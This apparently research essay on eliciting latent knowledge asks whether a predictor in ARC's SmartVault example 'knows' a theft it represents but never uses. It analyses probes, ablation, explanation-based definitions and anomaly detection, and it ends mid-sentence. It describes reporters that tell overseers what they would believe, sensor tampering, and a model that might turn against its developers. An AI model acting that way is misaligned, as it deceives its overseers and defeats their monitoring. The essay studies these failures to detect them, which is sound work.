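# Does a model know a fact it represents but never uses? Unused knowledge under explanation-based definitions

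## What does it mean to ask whether a predictor knows of a theft?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report facts that it knows but that its ordinary outputs do not show. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. They worried that a model could predict the future well enough for people to plan with it, while its predictions left out something those people would badly want to know.

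That statement depends heavily on the word "knows", which Christiano and colleagues did not formally define. They worked with cases so clear that they expected little dispute, and left the final decision to human judgment. Some alignment researchers have tried to improve on this by defining knowledge in terms of explanation. Roughly, a model knows a fact when the fact is part of the explanation of the model's predictions. This definition has trouble with a model that accurately records a fact but never uses that record to make predictions.

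### The vault

ARC's standard example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, which in the right combination could stop even a very sophisticated robber. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The system is built around a predictor, a model trained to take the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and predict the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the developers train a second model to imitate those judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage would be judged good. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, and many of them are too complicated for a person to follow.

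Choosing plans by their predicted footage is also a weakness. Some action sequences might end with a fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that no longer shows the room. The predicted footage would still show a diamond, so people would approve it and the search would not rule out the plan. More cameras would catch some of these plans, but Christiano and colleagues expected that remedy to fail against sufficiently sophisticated ones. They also thought that an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

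They proposed to ask the predictor instead, because they thought its accuracy suggested that it had the relevant information. Suppose a robber puts a false screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A predictor that correctly forecasts the rip must have worked out that there is a screen. In the same way, they argued, a model could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show unless it knew about the tampering.

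### Activations, loss, probes and ablation

A predictor of this kind is a neural network. The footage enters as a long list of numbers, and each layer turns the list into a new one, until the last layer produces the predicted image. The numbers produced by the layers in between are the network's activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights, which determine what each layer computes, stay fixed after training.

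Training adjusts the predictor's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predicted image is from the image the camera recorded. Because the loss compares images with images, being right about the diamond reduces it only where the diamond affects the picture.

To find out what the activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the simplest version, the linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a guess about the property. To study thefts, a researcher would collect activations from many scenes, label each scene "theft" or "no theft", and fit the probe's weights to the labels. If the probe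 then classifies new scenes well, the property is decodable, meaning that it can be recovered from the model's internal state.

Ablation is a test of what a signal does. The researcher removes an internal signal, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and looks at what happens to the output. With M for some measure of how well the output does, the effect of a signal S on an input x is

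effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced).

A large effect means that the model's performance on x depends on S. An effect of zero suggests that it does not, but Barez and colleagues warn that a network may hold a second copy of the same information, which can keep the output intact.

### Why asking the model is not enough

The predictor outputs images and cannot answer questions, so Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers them in ordinary language. People label the reporter's training data, and they can label only scenes they understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly on these scenes will also answer correctly on scenes where people can no longer tell what happened.

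Two very different reporters would pass this training. An honest reporter, which ARC calls a direct translator, works out from the predictor's internal state where the diamond is and answers accordingly. A human simulator takes the footage and the actions, computes what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. As long as people judge every training scene correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ once a theft leaves no visible trace. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sets their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" side by side:

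| Predicted footage | What happens in the vault | Human simulator | Honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | The diamond stays | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on the pedestal | A robber takes the diamond | Yes | No |

It is not obvious which of the two reporters training would find. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes. A penalty on complexity might favor the other reporter, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor describes the world in very fine detail, say atom by atom, the translation from atoms to diamonds may be more complex than the model of the human. Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer in both rows of the table, but a reporter can earn that reward by randomizing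 its behavior.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the people who give feedback never make a mistake during training but would make one in some situation outside it. Then a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem shows that such training cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that dishonest reporters are likely. It also covers only training that depends solely on behavior, so it does not apply to a method that inspects the activations and favors one reporter on that basis.

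Such a method needs an account of the beliefs that an honest answer would report. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest when it gives the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, so a mistaken agent can still be honest. They assume that this model contains the same variables as the world, which means that the agent always has some belief about whether the diamond is gone. Someone who examines the inside of a real network cannot assume this, and has to decide which of the many things in the activations count as the network's beliefs.

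### A theft between two frames

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, describes a heist that makes the decision hard. A robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of the video, so nothing changes on camera. The copy may even match the original down to the position of each atom.

During a heist, the picture stays the same for a different reason. On an ordinary day, the diamond looks stable because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays in place. During the heist, it looks stable because the robber deliberately built something that reflects light in the same way. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use this difference by finding the explanation for why the model keeps predicting a diamond on footage without tampering, then checking whether the same explanation covers a new prediction. If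 the model predicts a diamond for some other reason, the owner should be suspicious.

The check assumes that the predictor's forecast depends on its representation of the theft. A detailed simulation of the vault would meet this condition, since it would have to simulate the old diamond being carried out and the new one being brought in before it could draw the next frame. A cruder predictor need not meet it. Suppose one part of the predictor tracks the people and objects in the vault. From the robber's approach and the planned actions, this part infers that a swap is taking place and sets an activation that represents "theft". A separate part draws the image by continuing the last frame, so it draws a diamond on the pedestal because there was one a moment ago. The theft activation has no connection to the drawing part, but the predicted image is still correct because the copy is perfect.

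A probe trained on the first part's activations would recover the theft. Ablating the theft activation would change neither the predicted image nor the loss. In this case, that is because the drawing part does not use the theft in any form, not because there is a second copy elsewhere. The theft is then an idle fact, one that the model represents but that plays no part in explaining the behaviors under examination. Idle facts are not especially unusual. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

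The swap also removes the evidence that made the earlier cases clear. With the ripping screen, the predictor's accuracy was a reason to credit it with knowledge, because it could not have forecast the rip without registering the screen. Here, a predictor with no theft-tracking part would have produced the same correct image, so the image's accuracy is no evidence that the predictor knows anything about the theft. Yet anyone who could read the one activation would learn from the model that the diamond is gone.

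### Representing a fact, using it and reporting it

People who disagree about whether the predictor knows of the theft may be answering different questions. They may be asking whether the predictor represents the theft, whether it uses that information to make its predictions, or whether it would report the theft if asked.

A model represents the theft if its activations carry the information that it occurred. Probes can provide evidence of this, but a probe trained on thefts may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies them, such as a person standing close to the pedestal.

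A model uses information if its output depends on it, and a probe cannot settle whether it does. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls it well established that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model makes causal use of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. At some places in the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately, but changing the activations no longer affected the model's answer. At some places in the middle layers, changing the activations did flip the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly concluded that many of the features probes rely on work mainly as readouts and have little effect on the model's behavior.

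Reporting a fact is also different from using it, because a model can depend heavily on a fact and still keep it out of its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points out that the gap between what a model represents and what it reports has some experimental support. For example, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trained a language model to describe a secret word without ever stating it, then recovered the word, "dance", from the model's internal state. That model presumably used the word constantly, since its hints had to fit it. The vault's predictor, by contrast, does not use the fact of the theft, and it is not withholding that fact either, because it has no way to report it.

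Whether the theft gets reported depends on the reporter. One that reads the theft activation could announce the theft even though the predictor never uses that activation, while a human simulator would answer that the diamond is still on the pedestal. It is harder to say whether the human simulator's answer is a failure, because in ELK a reporter is supposed to pass on what the predictor knows. If the unused record is knowledge, this is the sort of answer ARC set out to prevent. If it is not, the reporter has withheld nothing that the predictor knew, even though the owner has lost the diamond and the vault's AI contained an accurate record of the theft.

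Under an explanation-based definition, whether a predictor knows of a theft that it represents but doesn't use depends on which of its behaviors we want to explain. If we only want to explain a single correct image, the representation of the theft plays no role. But the predictor might use the same activation to predict the correct image on other footage, where a thief leaves the pedestal empty. It remains an open question whether explaining more of the predictor's behavior would determine whether it knows of the theft.

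## What do explanation-based definitions of knowing require?

No single document sets out an explanation-based definition in full. ARC's 2021 report lists signs that a model knows something, Christiano later stated a stricter condition, and a 2022 ARC post supplied the idea of explaining a model's predictions. A critic who commented on that post came closest to stating a definition.

### Seven informal criteria

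In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues defined a solution to ELK as a model that never gives an answer when it unambiguously "knows" that another is better. They did not define "knows", but in an appendix they listed seven features they looked for when trying to show that a method fails. They would describe a case in which a model answers A although A′ is better. If the case had all seven features, they took it as strong evidence that the model knew A′ was better.

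Four of the features ensure that the question is fair. It must concern something in the world, Z, and its meaning must be clear both in this case and in the training examples. The answers A and A′ must be very different. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must understand how people talk about Z, and must answer correctly in cases where people could work out Z and a correct answer would lower its loss. The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" can meet all four fairly easily.

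The other three link Z to the model's loss:

- Z matters to the loss, so that outputs would have scored very differently if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation causes the model to achieve a lower loss.
- On the input in question, the model's output has a much lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have in a counterfactual world where A was right. The same feature of the computation is responsible.

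The ripping screen example meets these conditions. Let Z be whether there is a screen in front of the camera, and suppose an activation that tracks the screen makes the predictor forecast the rip. If the screen is there, the forecast matches the footage and the loss is low. If there were no screen, nothing would rip, and the same forecast would be badly wrong.

The most important requirement is that the correlation *cause* the lower loss. This excludes correlations that don't affect how well the model predicts. In the swapped-diamond example, the theft activation correlates with theft but doesn't lower the loss.

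The appendix's list describes clear failures. A fact the model represents but never uses isn't one of those, so the appendix leaves open whether the model knows it. Christiano and colleagues wrote twice that they did not mean the criteria as necessary conditions, so a model can know a fact that fails one of them. They did not treat the list as strictly sufficient either. They could imagine a case with all seven features in which the model intuitively did not know that A′ was better, and they expected people to debate such a case.

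A more precise definition would not have fixed any of the methods they had considered, because each already failed on a clear case. They did not really expect a formal definition before somebody solved the problem.

Another appendix of the report contains an early version of the appeal to explanation. People expect a reporter's answers to be consistent. For example, if the diamond is in the room after ten minutes, it is probably still there after eleven. An honest reporter's answers would be consistent because they expose a relationship that already exists inside the predictor, whereas a human simulator's would be consistent largely because it searches for answers that people would find consistent. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use this difference to tell the two reporters apart.

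They were unsure what counts as a reason. The least informative reason would be "just because", meaning that someone runs the whole computation on many inputs and finds that the answers are consistent. A better reason might be that one neuron represents the diamond at ten minutes, another represents it at eleven, and a large weight connects them. They said this was probably the approach that excited them most, but also called it pretty vague.

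### Christiano's use condition

Christiano gave a stricter account in a reply to Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who had proposed three levels of knowledge. On this account, a model knows the value of X only when it behaves differently based on that value in order to obtain a lower loss. A model can meet this use condition without having a purpose, as long as its output depends on X and the dependence improves its predictions.

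Demski's levels help to show how much this excludes. At the broadest level, the predictor knows anything that one could infer from its activity, however long the inference takes. If it knows how somebody set up a row of dominoes, it counts as knowing how they will fall. The middle level requires that a short, fast program could read the fact from a record of the predictor's computation. Demski adds the program's length K to the logarithm of its running time T, and says that the predictor has "L-knowledge" of the fact if

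K + log T < L

for some chosen limit L. At the narrowest level, the predictor must also know that it knows.

A reliable theft activation would satisfy the middle level for a fairly low L, because a probe that reads one activation is a short, fast program. But being easy to read is not enough for Christiano, and the activation would fail his use condition because the predicted image does not depend on it. Christiano also does not require self-knowledge, since a model's behavior could depend on an estimate of X without the model having any insight into that dependence.

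He admitted that the use condition "definitely isn't well-defined", called this the main way ELK itself is not well defined, and said he would love to fix it. But in line with the report, he thought the matter could wait while the known failures were obvious. He added that it can't wait for anyone who argues that ELK is impossible, because those arguments very often rely on cases where it isn't clear whether the model knows.

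He cared about use because of the reporter's complexity. The ELK report allows an honest reporter to be arbitrarily complex, and Demski objected that this would make ELK intractable. Christiano replied that the reporter may become arbitrarily complex as the predictor does, but might not become arbitrarily complex *relative to* the predictor. For example, it might always have 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. The reporter for an enormous predictor would then be enormous too, but learning both together might still not be much harder than learning the predictor alone.

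If "knowledge" covers only what the predictor uses to get a low loss, there is some hope of a bound of this kind:

complexity of the honest reporter ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that uses the facts + a term that depends only on the human's model of the world.

The reasoning seems to be that a predictor whose output depends on X must already contain the machinery to work out and use X. The reporter could rely on that machinery and would only have to add a translation into human concepts, for example from arrangements of atoms to "diamond". The predictor may have no such machinery for a fact it doesn't use. Its activations might determine that fact only in the sense that an encrypted book determines its text, and decoding the fact could take far more computation than the predictor performs.

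Christiano offered this as a hope, and it has a gap. A predictor might use the positions of the diamond and the walls without ever combining them, so answering even "Is the diamond inside the vault?" would need an extra step. People can ask questions that need many more steps, and the human's model would have to account for all the added complexity.

The argument also supports a weaker claim than the use condition. Some unused facts may be prohibitively hard to extract, which is a good reason not to demand that a reporter reveal every one, but not a reason to think that the model does not know them. The argument does not apply to the theft activation, which is easy to read.

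Applied strictly, the use condition also gives an odd result in a case close to ELK's original motivation. Once a screen covers the camera, what happens behind it may no longer affect the footage. A predictor that kept tracking the robber behind the screen would not count as knowing where the robber was, unless the robber's movements affected what the camera showed later.

### Explaining a regularity

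The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post starts from a pattern in the model's predictions, such as a diamond that appears to stay where it is. The pattern is very specific, involving millions of pixels, several cameras whose views agree, and a diamond whose appearance hardly changes over time. One explanation, which the post calls teleological, is that developers trained the model to match reality, and real footage looks like this. A mechanistic explanation shows how this particular computation produces the pattern on this range of inputs, without referring to where the weights came from.

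ARC wants a mechanistic explanation. The weights and inputs determine what the model will do, so it should be possible to explain any of its behaviors without mentioning training. The owner can also check whether a mechanistic explanation still holds on a new input, where the model might produce the same prediction in a different way.

The post states the problem with a function f that turns the model's output into a number, for instance the degree to which the predicted footage shows a safe diamond. On a training set D, f(x) varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x\*, the task is to find how much of the difference

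f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the same reasons that explain the variation on D. If those reasons leave much of the difference unaccounted for, something new is going on in the model. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method would look for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way.

The same output can have different reasons. A circuit that outputs 1 when either A or B is true can do so because of A or because of B. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano gives the example of a test for prime numbers, which checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes, but so do some numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. They pass "by coincidence", and a small change to the test detects them. Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct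 mechanisms and no efficient way to tell which had produced a given output. He asked for counterexamples, because such cases would be a serious problem for the approach if they were common.

### Heuristic arguments

It is probably hopeless to look for a proof that a large predictor will show a stable diamond. ARC instead wants to use heuristic arguments, which estimate a model's behavior from its structure and remain open to correction. (The 2022 post mentions causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, as another possible notion of explanation.)

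Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that raises an alarm only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the system indicates that they are independent, so multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring such a probability by running the system on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them. Unlike a valid proof, the estimate is vulnerable to new information. It would have to rise if later evidence showed that the conditions tend to occur together.

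For a neural network, the argument can proceed layer by layer. One method summarizes a layer's activations by their averages and how they vary together, treats them as normally distributed, and calculates the same summary for the next layer, without running the network on any particular input. If the estimate is off by more than chance would allow, ARC expects that the network has some structure missing from the argument, which a better explanation would include. On this view, a fact belongs in an explanation if it makes the estimate more accurate.

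A behavior may have many such explanations, and some may be broad enough to also cover a heist. ARC therefore wants to search for a part of the full explanation that accounts for almost all of the model's behavior on the training set but not for the new prediction. If such a part exists, the owner should treat the prediction as suspicious.

### Kumar's objection

Ramana Kumar objected in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post that the approach seemed to solve ELK by definition. As he understood it, "the predictor knows P" simply meant that some mechanistic explanation of the outputs starts from an assumption of P in the predictor's world model. One could then declare ELK solved, because one can search over explanations and compare them.

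He concluded that the approach was unfalsifiable, though he wasn't very confident. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts that a diamond will look safe and knows that it is unsafe, even though the usual explanation for safe-looking diamonds still applies. But if knowing that the diamond is unsafe means that this fact helps explain the output, then the usual explanation does not apply, so no case could meet all the conditions.

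Christiano disagreed, replying that much of the plan could fail for technical reasons. ARC might never find a suitable notion of explanation, an efficient way to produce explanations, or a way to use them without constant false alarms. He agreed that the plan also depends on a "fuzzier philosophical claim", which is that if *every* small heuristic argument that explains the model's behavior on the training set also applies to the current input, then the model does not know that anything weird is happening on this input.

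He thinks that claim can be wrong because people have a notion of knowing that does not come from the definition. They could look for a model that, intuitively, knows the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument separates them. Another counterexample would be a model that training has led to carry out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, when no heuristic argument separates the tampering from the normal case. If ARC manages to formalize and find heuristic arguments, researchers could also test whether the method detects tampering in real models.

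I think this answers the charge of unfalsifiability, but it makes the intuitive judgment very important. The predictor that draws each frame by continuing the last one may be the kind of case Christiano described. The explanation "the drawing part copies the diamond from the previous frame" accounts for the image both on an ordinary day and during the swap. Readers who feel that the model knows about the theft, because it has an accurate record of it, will see a counterexample, while those who feel that an unconnected record is not knowledge will see the definition working as it should.

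Kumar worried similarly that the usual explanation might refer to a group of circuits that only behaves like object permanence on the training data. The explanation could then still account for the predictions when the original diamond was gone. Christiano thought this did not look possible and asked for a concrete example, including what would be happening in the world and what kind of circuit would be involved. The frame-continuing predictor looks like such an example, but it is a crude model, and Christiano was more concerned with models that understand enough to be dangerous.

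### The definition and its parameter

Kumar's version mentions "the outputs" without saying which ones. With that gap filled, the explanation-based definition becomes:

**M knows P relative to behaviors B if P figures in the best explanation of B.**

M is the model, and B is the set of behaviors to be explained, which are certain outputs on a stated set of inputs. B could be one predicted image, all the images the model predicts on its training set, or everything it would predict on a wider range of inputs. "Figures in" means that the explanation relies on the model's internal representation of P. A mechanistic explanation of the model's prediction has to involve something inside the model, although the theft itself may explain why a camera records certain footage. "Best" has no agreed meaning yet, but presumably the explanation should be accurate and fairly short.

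This condition is close to the use condition, but the two differ when a fact never varies. Suppose a toy model multiplies two internal numbers, X and Z, where X is 1 on every input in B and Z is 2, 4 or 6. An explanation of why the model outputs 2, 4 and 6 has to include the fact that X is 1. But the average of X is also 1, so replacing X with its average changes nothing, and this kind of ablation would suggest that X is useless.

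Christiano discussed a more serious version in reply to Vikrant Varma, another commenter on the Alignment Research Center post. Suppose a model considers on each input whether to tell the truth or turn against its developers, and always decides to tell the truth on the training set. A good explanation of its training behavior will include this decision, because the estimate would be completely wrong without it. But replacing the decision with the constant "tell the truth" would give the same behavior on the training set, so a smaller explanation that uses the constant would still account for the variation there. The smaller explanation would fail on the first input where the model decided to lie, which is why Christiano thought the method would flag that input.

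So the model's decision helps to explain what it does in training, although it never makes the model behave differently there. The use condition can cover this case if it counts how the model would behave if the decision were different. In the toy model, setting X to 0 would turn every output into 0, but that behavior is outside the original B. Whether a constant helps to explain B can also depend on whether B consists of the outputs themselves or only the differences between them. A constant helps to explain why the outputs are 2, 4 and 6, but an explanation of the differences could treat the 1 as a fixed part of the machinery.

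None of this applies to the theft activation, which is unused in a stronger sense. Setting it to any value, including its average, would not change the image of the swapped diamond.

### What ARC has changed since 2022

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) recent work bears mostly on the word "best". *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided ARC's plan into formalizing heuristic arguments, finding sufficiently specific explanations of important behaviors, and checking whether a particular instance is "because of" an explanation, but it gave no standard for when an explanation is good enough. *Competing with sampling* proposes that an explanation is adequate if an algorithm using it can estimate the model's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in a comparable amount of time.

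The first attempt at stating this had a loophole. The explanation could simply write down the correct average, which would give a perfect estimate and explain nothing. Alignment Research Center closed it by splitting the model's input into a context c and a remainder x, and requiring good estimates for randomly chosen contexts. If G is the algorithm's estimate for a context and M(c, x) is the model's output, the requirement is

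average over c of (G − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x) over x.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from sampling 1/ε² random values of x. The explanation must be no longer than roughly the size of the network, so it generally cannot list the answer for every context.

An explanation-based definition therefore seems to need a B varied enough that describing the model's structure is simpler than listing its outputs, though ARC does not draw this conclusion. If B is a single image or number, the simplest accurate explanation may just be a statement of the output. That explanation would include no internal facts, so the model would know nothing relative to B, even in cases like the ripping screen.

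ARC also says that these explanations are meant for an algorithm to use, and could be as incomprehensible to a person as the network itself. This makes it hard to apply a definition that requires P to appear in the explanation, because someone would still have to identify which part represents the theft. The anomaly detector avoids this difficulty because it reports only that a prediction has an unusual cause, not what the cause is.

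"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Roughly, ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the model's structure. If a mechanistic algorithm checks a hundred inputs and the model outputs 1 on all of them, the algorithm can't infer that the model outputs 1 on other inputs unless something in the model's structure supports that inference.

It is also unclear how much of a model an explanation should cover. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, ARC plans to use a measure of explanation quality that reflects how important each thing is, and to give the search for explanations a limited compute budget, rather than draw a clear line between what needs explaining and what doesn't. Matolcsi thinks that dividing up this budget is crucial and extremely hard, and that nobody knows how to do it. Under this plan, whether the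 explanation includes an unused record would depend partly on how much weight the measure gives to things that don't affect the model's performance.

The results so far do not test the definition. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling, but the estimates are for simple layered networks with random weights, which have not learned anything and so can hardly be said to know any facts.

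Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The definition depends on something like this, since it can't be applied to a behavior that has no good explanation. The second is that finding the explanations is tractable, which he thinks is less likely than not. ARC now plans to explain how models behave in training, predict how they will generalize, and use the predictions to design better loss functions. Christiano still believes explanations would help define losses in terms of the causes of a regularity, such as the real diamond behind the images. But ARC has not spent much time on that idea recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be the bottleneck.

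## Why does an unused note of a theft fail the definition?

The case of the swapped diamond is easier to examine in a predictor small enough to write out in full. Suppose each scene in the vault has two features. F is the brightness of the diamond in the last camera frame, which is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. T is 1 if a robber swaps the diamond before the next frame, and 0 otherwise. The lamp is on in half of the scenes and thefts happen in a tenth of them, independently of the lamp. The robber's copy reflects light exactly as the diamond did, so the next frame always has brightness F.

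### A predictor with two hidden units

The predictor has two hidden units. The first copies the last frame, so h₁ = F. The second works out from the robber's approach and the planned actions whether there is a theft, and it is always right, so h₂ = T. The predicted brightness is

ŷ = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂.

The loss is the squared difference between ŷ and the brightness that the camera records. It is 0 in every scene.

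A probe that outputs "theft" whenever h₂ is above 0.5 has an accuracy of 100%. Always outputting "no theft" would be right 90% of the time, and a probe on h₁ could do no better, because the brightness is unrelated to the theft. The second unit carries about 0.47 bits of information about the theft, the maximum when thefts have a probability of 0.1, but the predicted image carries none.

Ablation, however, shows that the predictor uses the first unit but not the second. Replacing h₁ with its average, 0.5, makes the predictor forecast a brightness of 0.5 in every scene. Each forecast is then off by 0.5, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.25. Replacing h₂ with its average, 0.1, leaves the loss at 0, because the predictor multiplies that unit's value by 0.

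*Causal scrubbing* gives a more formal test of the same thing. A researcher states a hypothesis about how the network produces a behavior, replaces activations that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable, and measures how well the network still performs. If the hypothesis is that the image depends only on h₁, the researcher can replace each scene's h₂ with another scene's, so a theft scene often gets a 0. The loss stays at 0 and the hypothesis passes. But the hypothesis that both units matter would also pass, since it permits fewer replacements. To exclude the theft from the explanation, we also need a reason to prefer the shorter hypothesis.

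### The shortest explanation of the image

Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* offers such a reason. It scores an explanation by a sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits, and a lower total is better. The first term grows with the number of things the explanation has to point out. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still is, given the explanation.

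ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR gate takes 1 bit and reduces the total of explanation and surprise to about 107 bits, because an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. A fuller explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. This takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise, since "something or its negation" is always true.

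The same accounting works for the predictor. Suppose its forecast matches the last frame in 100 scenes, which is 100 bits of surprise with no explanation. Suppose also, for illustration, that it takes 10 bits to say that h₁ copies the frame and the output copies h₁. The matches are then certain, so no surprise remains and the total is 10 bits. Adding that h₂ records thefts might take another 5 bits, for a total of 15. The exact numbers of bits don't matter, because once the remaining surprise is 0, no further fact can reduce it.

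So the best explanation of the images does not include the theft. A careful explanation may have to include the second unit's weight of 0, but not what the unit represents. Under the explanation-based definition, with the predicted images as the behaviors B, the model does not know of the theft.

The forecast was *right* because the robber copied the diamond skillfully, which is a fact about the vault and doesn't involve h₂.

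ARC's planned anomaly detector would treat the unit the same way. According to *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the plan, ordinary outlier detection wrongly gives equal weight to every direction in the activations, although some influence the model's behavior much more than others. ARC hopes to find the features that causally explain the model's good performance and look for outliers only among those. In the small predictor, h₂ averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a theft puts it three standard deviations above its average. An ordinary detector could easily flag that, but one that checked only h₁ would find nothing unusual.

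ARC may since have moved toward explanations that would include the unit. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC, presumably Christiano, wrote that ARC now wants a single explanation of the model itself, rather than explanations picked to answer specific questions. This explanation would have roughly as many parameters as the model and help an algorithm answer typical questions about it. It would cover a much larger set of behaviors than the images, and it would probably include the machinery that detects thefts, since that machinery is part of the model's structure.

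### When can a prediction bypass the theft?

The case requires a correct forecast that doesn't rely on the theft. The small predictor can produce one by repeating the last frame, which gives the right image whenever the robber's copy is perfect.

A predictor that simulated the swap in detail would use its representation of the theft, so the theft would count as known under the definition. Christiano and colleagues had this sort of predictor in mind when they wrote that if a model predicts a diamond on camera *because* the robber is going to tamper with the camera, its internal state must somehow reflect the tampering.

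Even so, the predictor they used as their main test case has room for an unused theft. It works with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which others. It fixes the footage so far and the planned actions A, computes the probabilities of all the other variables, and outputs the ones for the future video. Suppose its network has an arrow from the actions to the theft, but none from the theft to the next frame. Then

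P(next frame | F, A) = Σ P(T | A) × P(next frame | F) = P(next frame | F),

where the sum runs over theft and no theft. The two probabilities P(T | A) add up to 1, so the theft drops out of the forecast. But the predictor has still computed the probability of a theft, because it computes the probability of everything.

Training affects whether a theft unit in a neural network stays unused. If the robber's copies were slightly dull, with 80% of the diamond's brightness, a predictor that copied the last frame would be off by 0.2 whenever there was a theft and the lamp was on. That happens in 5% of scenes, so its average loss would be 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. The predictor could remove this small loss by using the theft unit, so training would tend to connect the unit to the prediction. If the copies were perfect, using the unit would not reduce the loss.

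Training on these images also does nothing to build the theft unit or keep it accurate, because changes to the unit don't affect the loss while its weight is 0. A penalty on large weights would gradually remove it. The unit must have come from somewhere else, perhaps an earlier stage of training in which robbers left visible traces, or another task that the same network performs. Real networks seem to contain such information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

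### Six kinds of idle unit

A theft unit can be idle in several senses. In each case below, replacing the unit with its average leaves the loss on the images under study unchanged. The definition does not treat these cases alike, and a different intervention can usually distinguish them.

| The theft unit | Does it help to explain the images? | What would reveal a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Has no connection to any output | No | Nothing |
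| Is connected, but constant in the scenes studied | Yes, unless the explanation covers only differences between images | Setting the unit to 1 |
| Has a duplicate | Yes | Ablating both units |
| Has two effects that cancel | Usually | Blocking one of the effects |
| Affects only other outputs | No | Measuring those outputs |
| Affects only later images | Not the early ones | Measuring the later images |

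**No connection.** This is the original predictor. No value of h₂ would change any output.

Suppose robbers leave nothing on the pedestal, so the brightness falls to 0 after a theft. The predictor outputs 0 if h₂ is above 0.5, and otherwise outputs h₁. If the researcher studies only scenes without thefts, h₂ is always 0, so ablating it by replacing it with its average changes nothing. But setting it to 1 would make every predicted image dark and raise the loss from 0 to 0.5.

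Like the multiplier that was always 1, the unit helps explain the images but not the differences between them. Relative to these scenes, the model knows that there has been *no* theft. If the researcher adds scenes with thefts, the unit is no longer idle. The researcher also needs those scenes to train a probe, which can't learn to recognize thefts from footage that has none.

In the **duplicated** case, robbers again leave nothing behind, but the predictor has a third unit, h₃, which equals T just as h₂ does. It forecasts darkness if either theft unit is above 0.5. Replacing only one of them with 0.1 has no effect, because the other still equals T. Replacing both makes the predictor miss every theft, so it is wrong in the 5% of scenes that have both a theft and a lit lamp, and the loss rises to 0.05.

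Under the definition, the model knows of the theft here, because nobody could explain why the predicted image goes dark in exactly these scenes without referring to the theft signal. A full explanation has to include both units, since the image stays bright on an ordinary day only because both are at 0. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would instead conclude that neither matters and that the predictor doesn't use the theft.

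The ablation is flawed. *Decodability is Not Causality* cites work showing that such an intervention must be complete, removing all of the property in question, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone. Ablating one of two copies is incomplete because it removes a unit while the information remains in the other copy. Ablating both gives the same answer as the explanation.

**Cancelling.** With perfect copies, a predictor that reasons about the robber could compute

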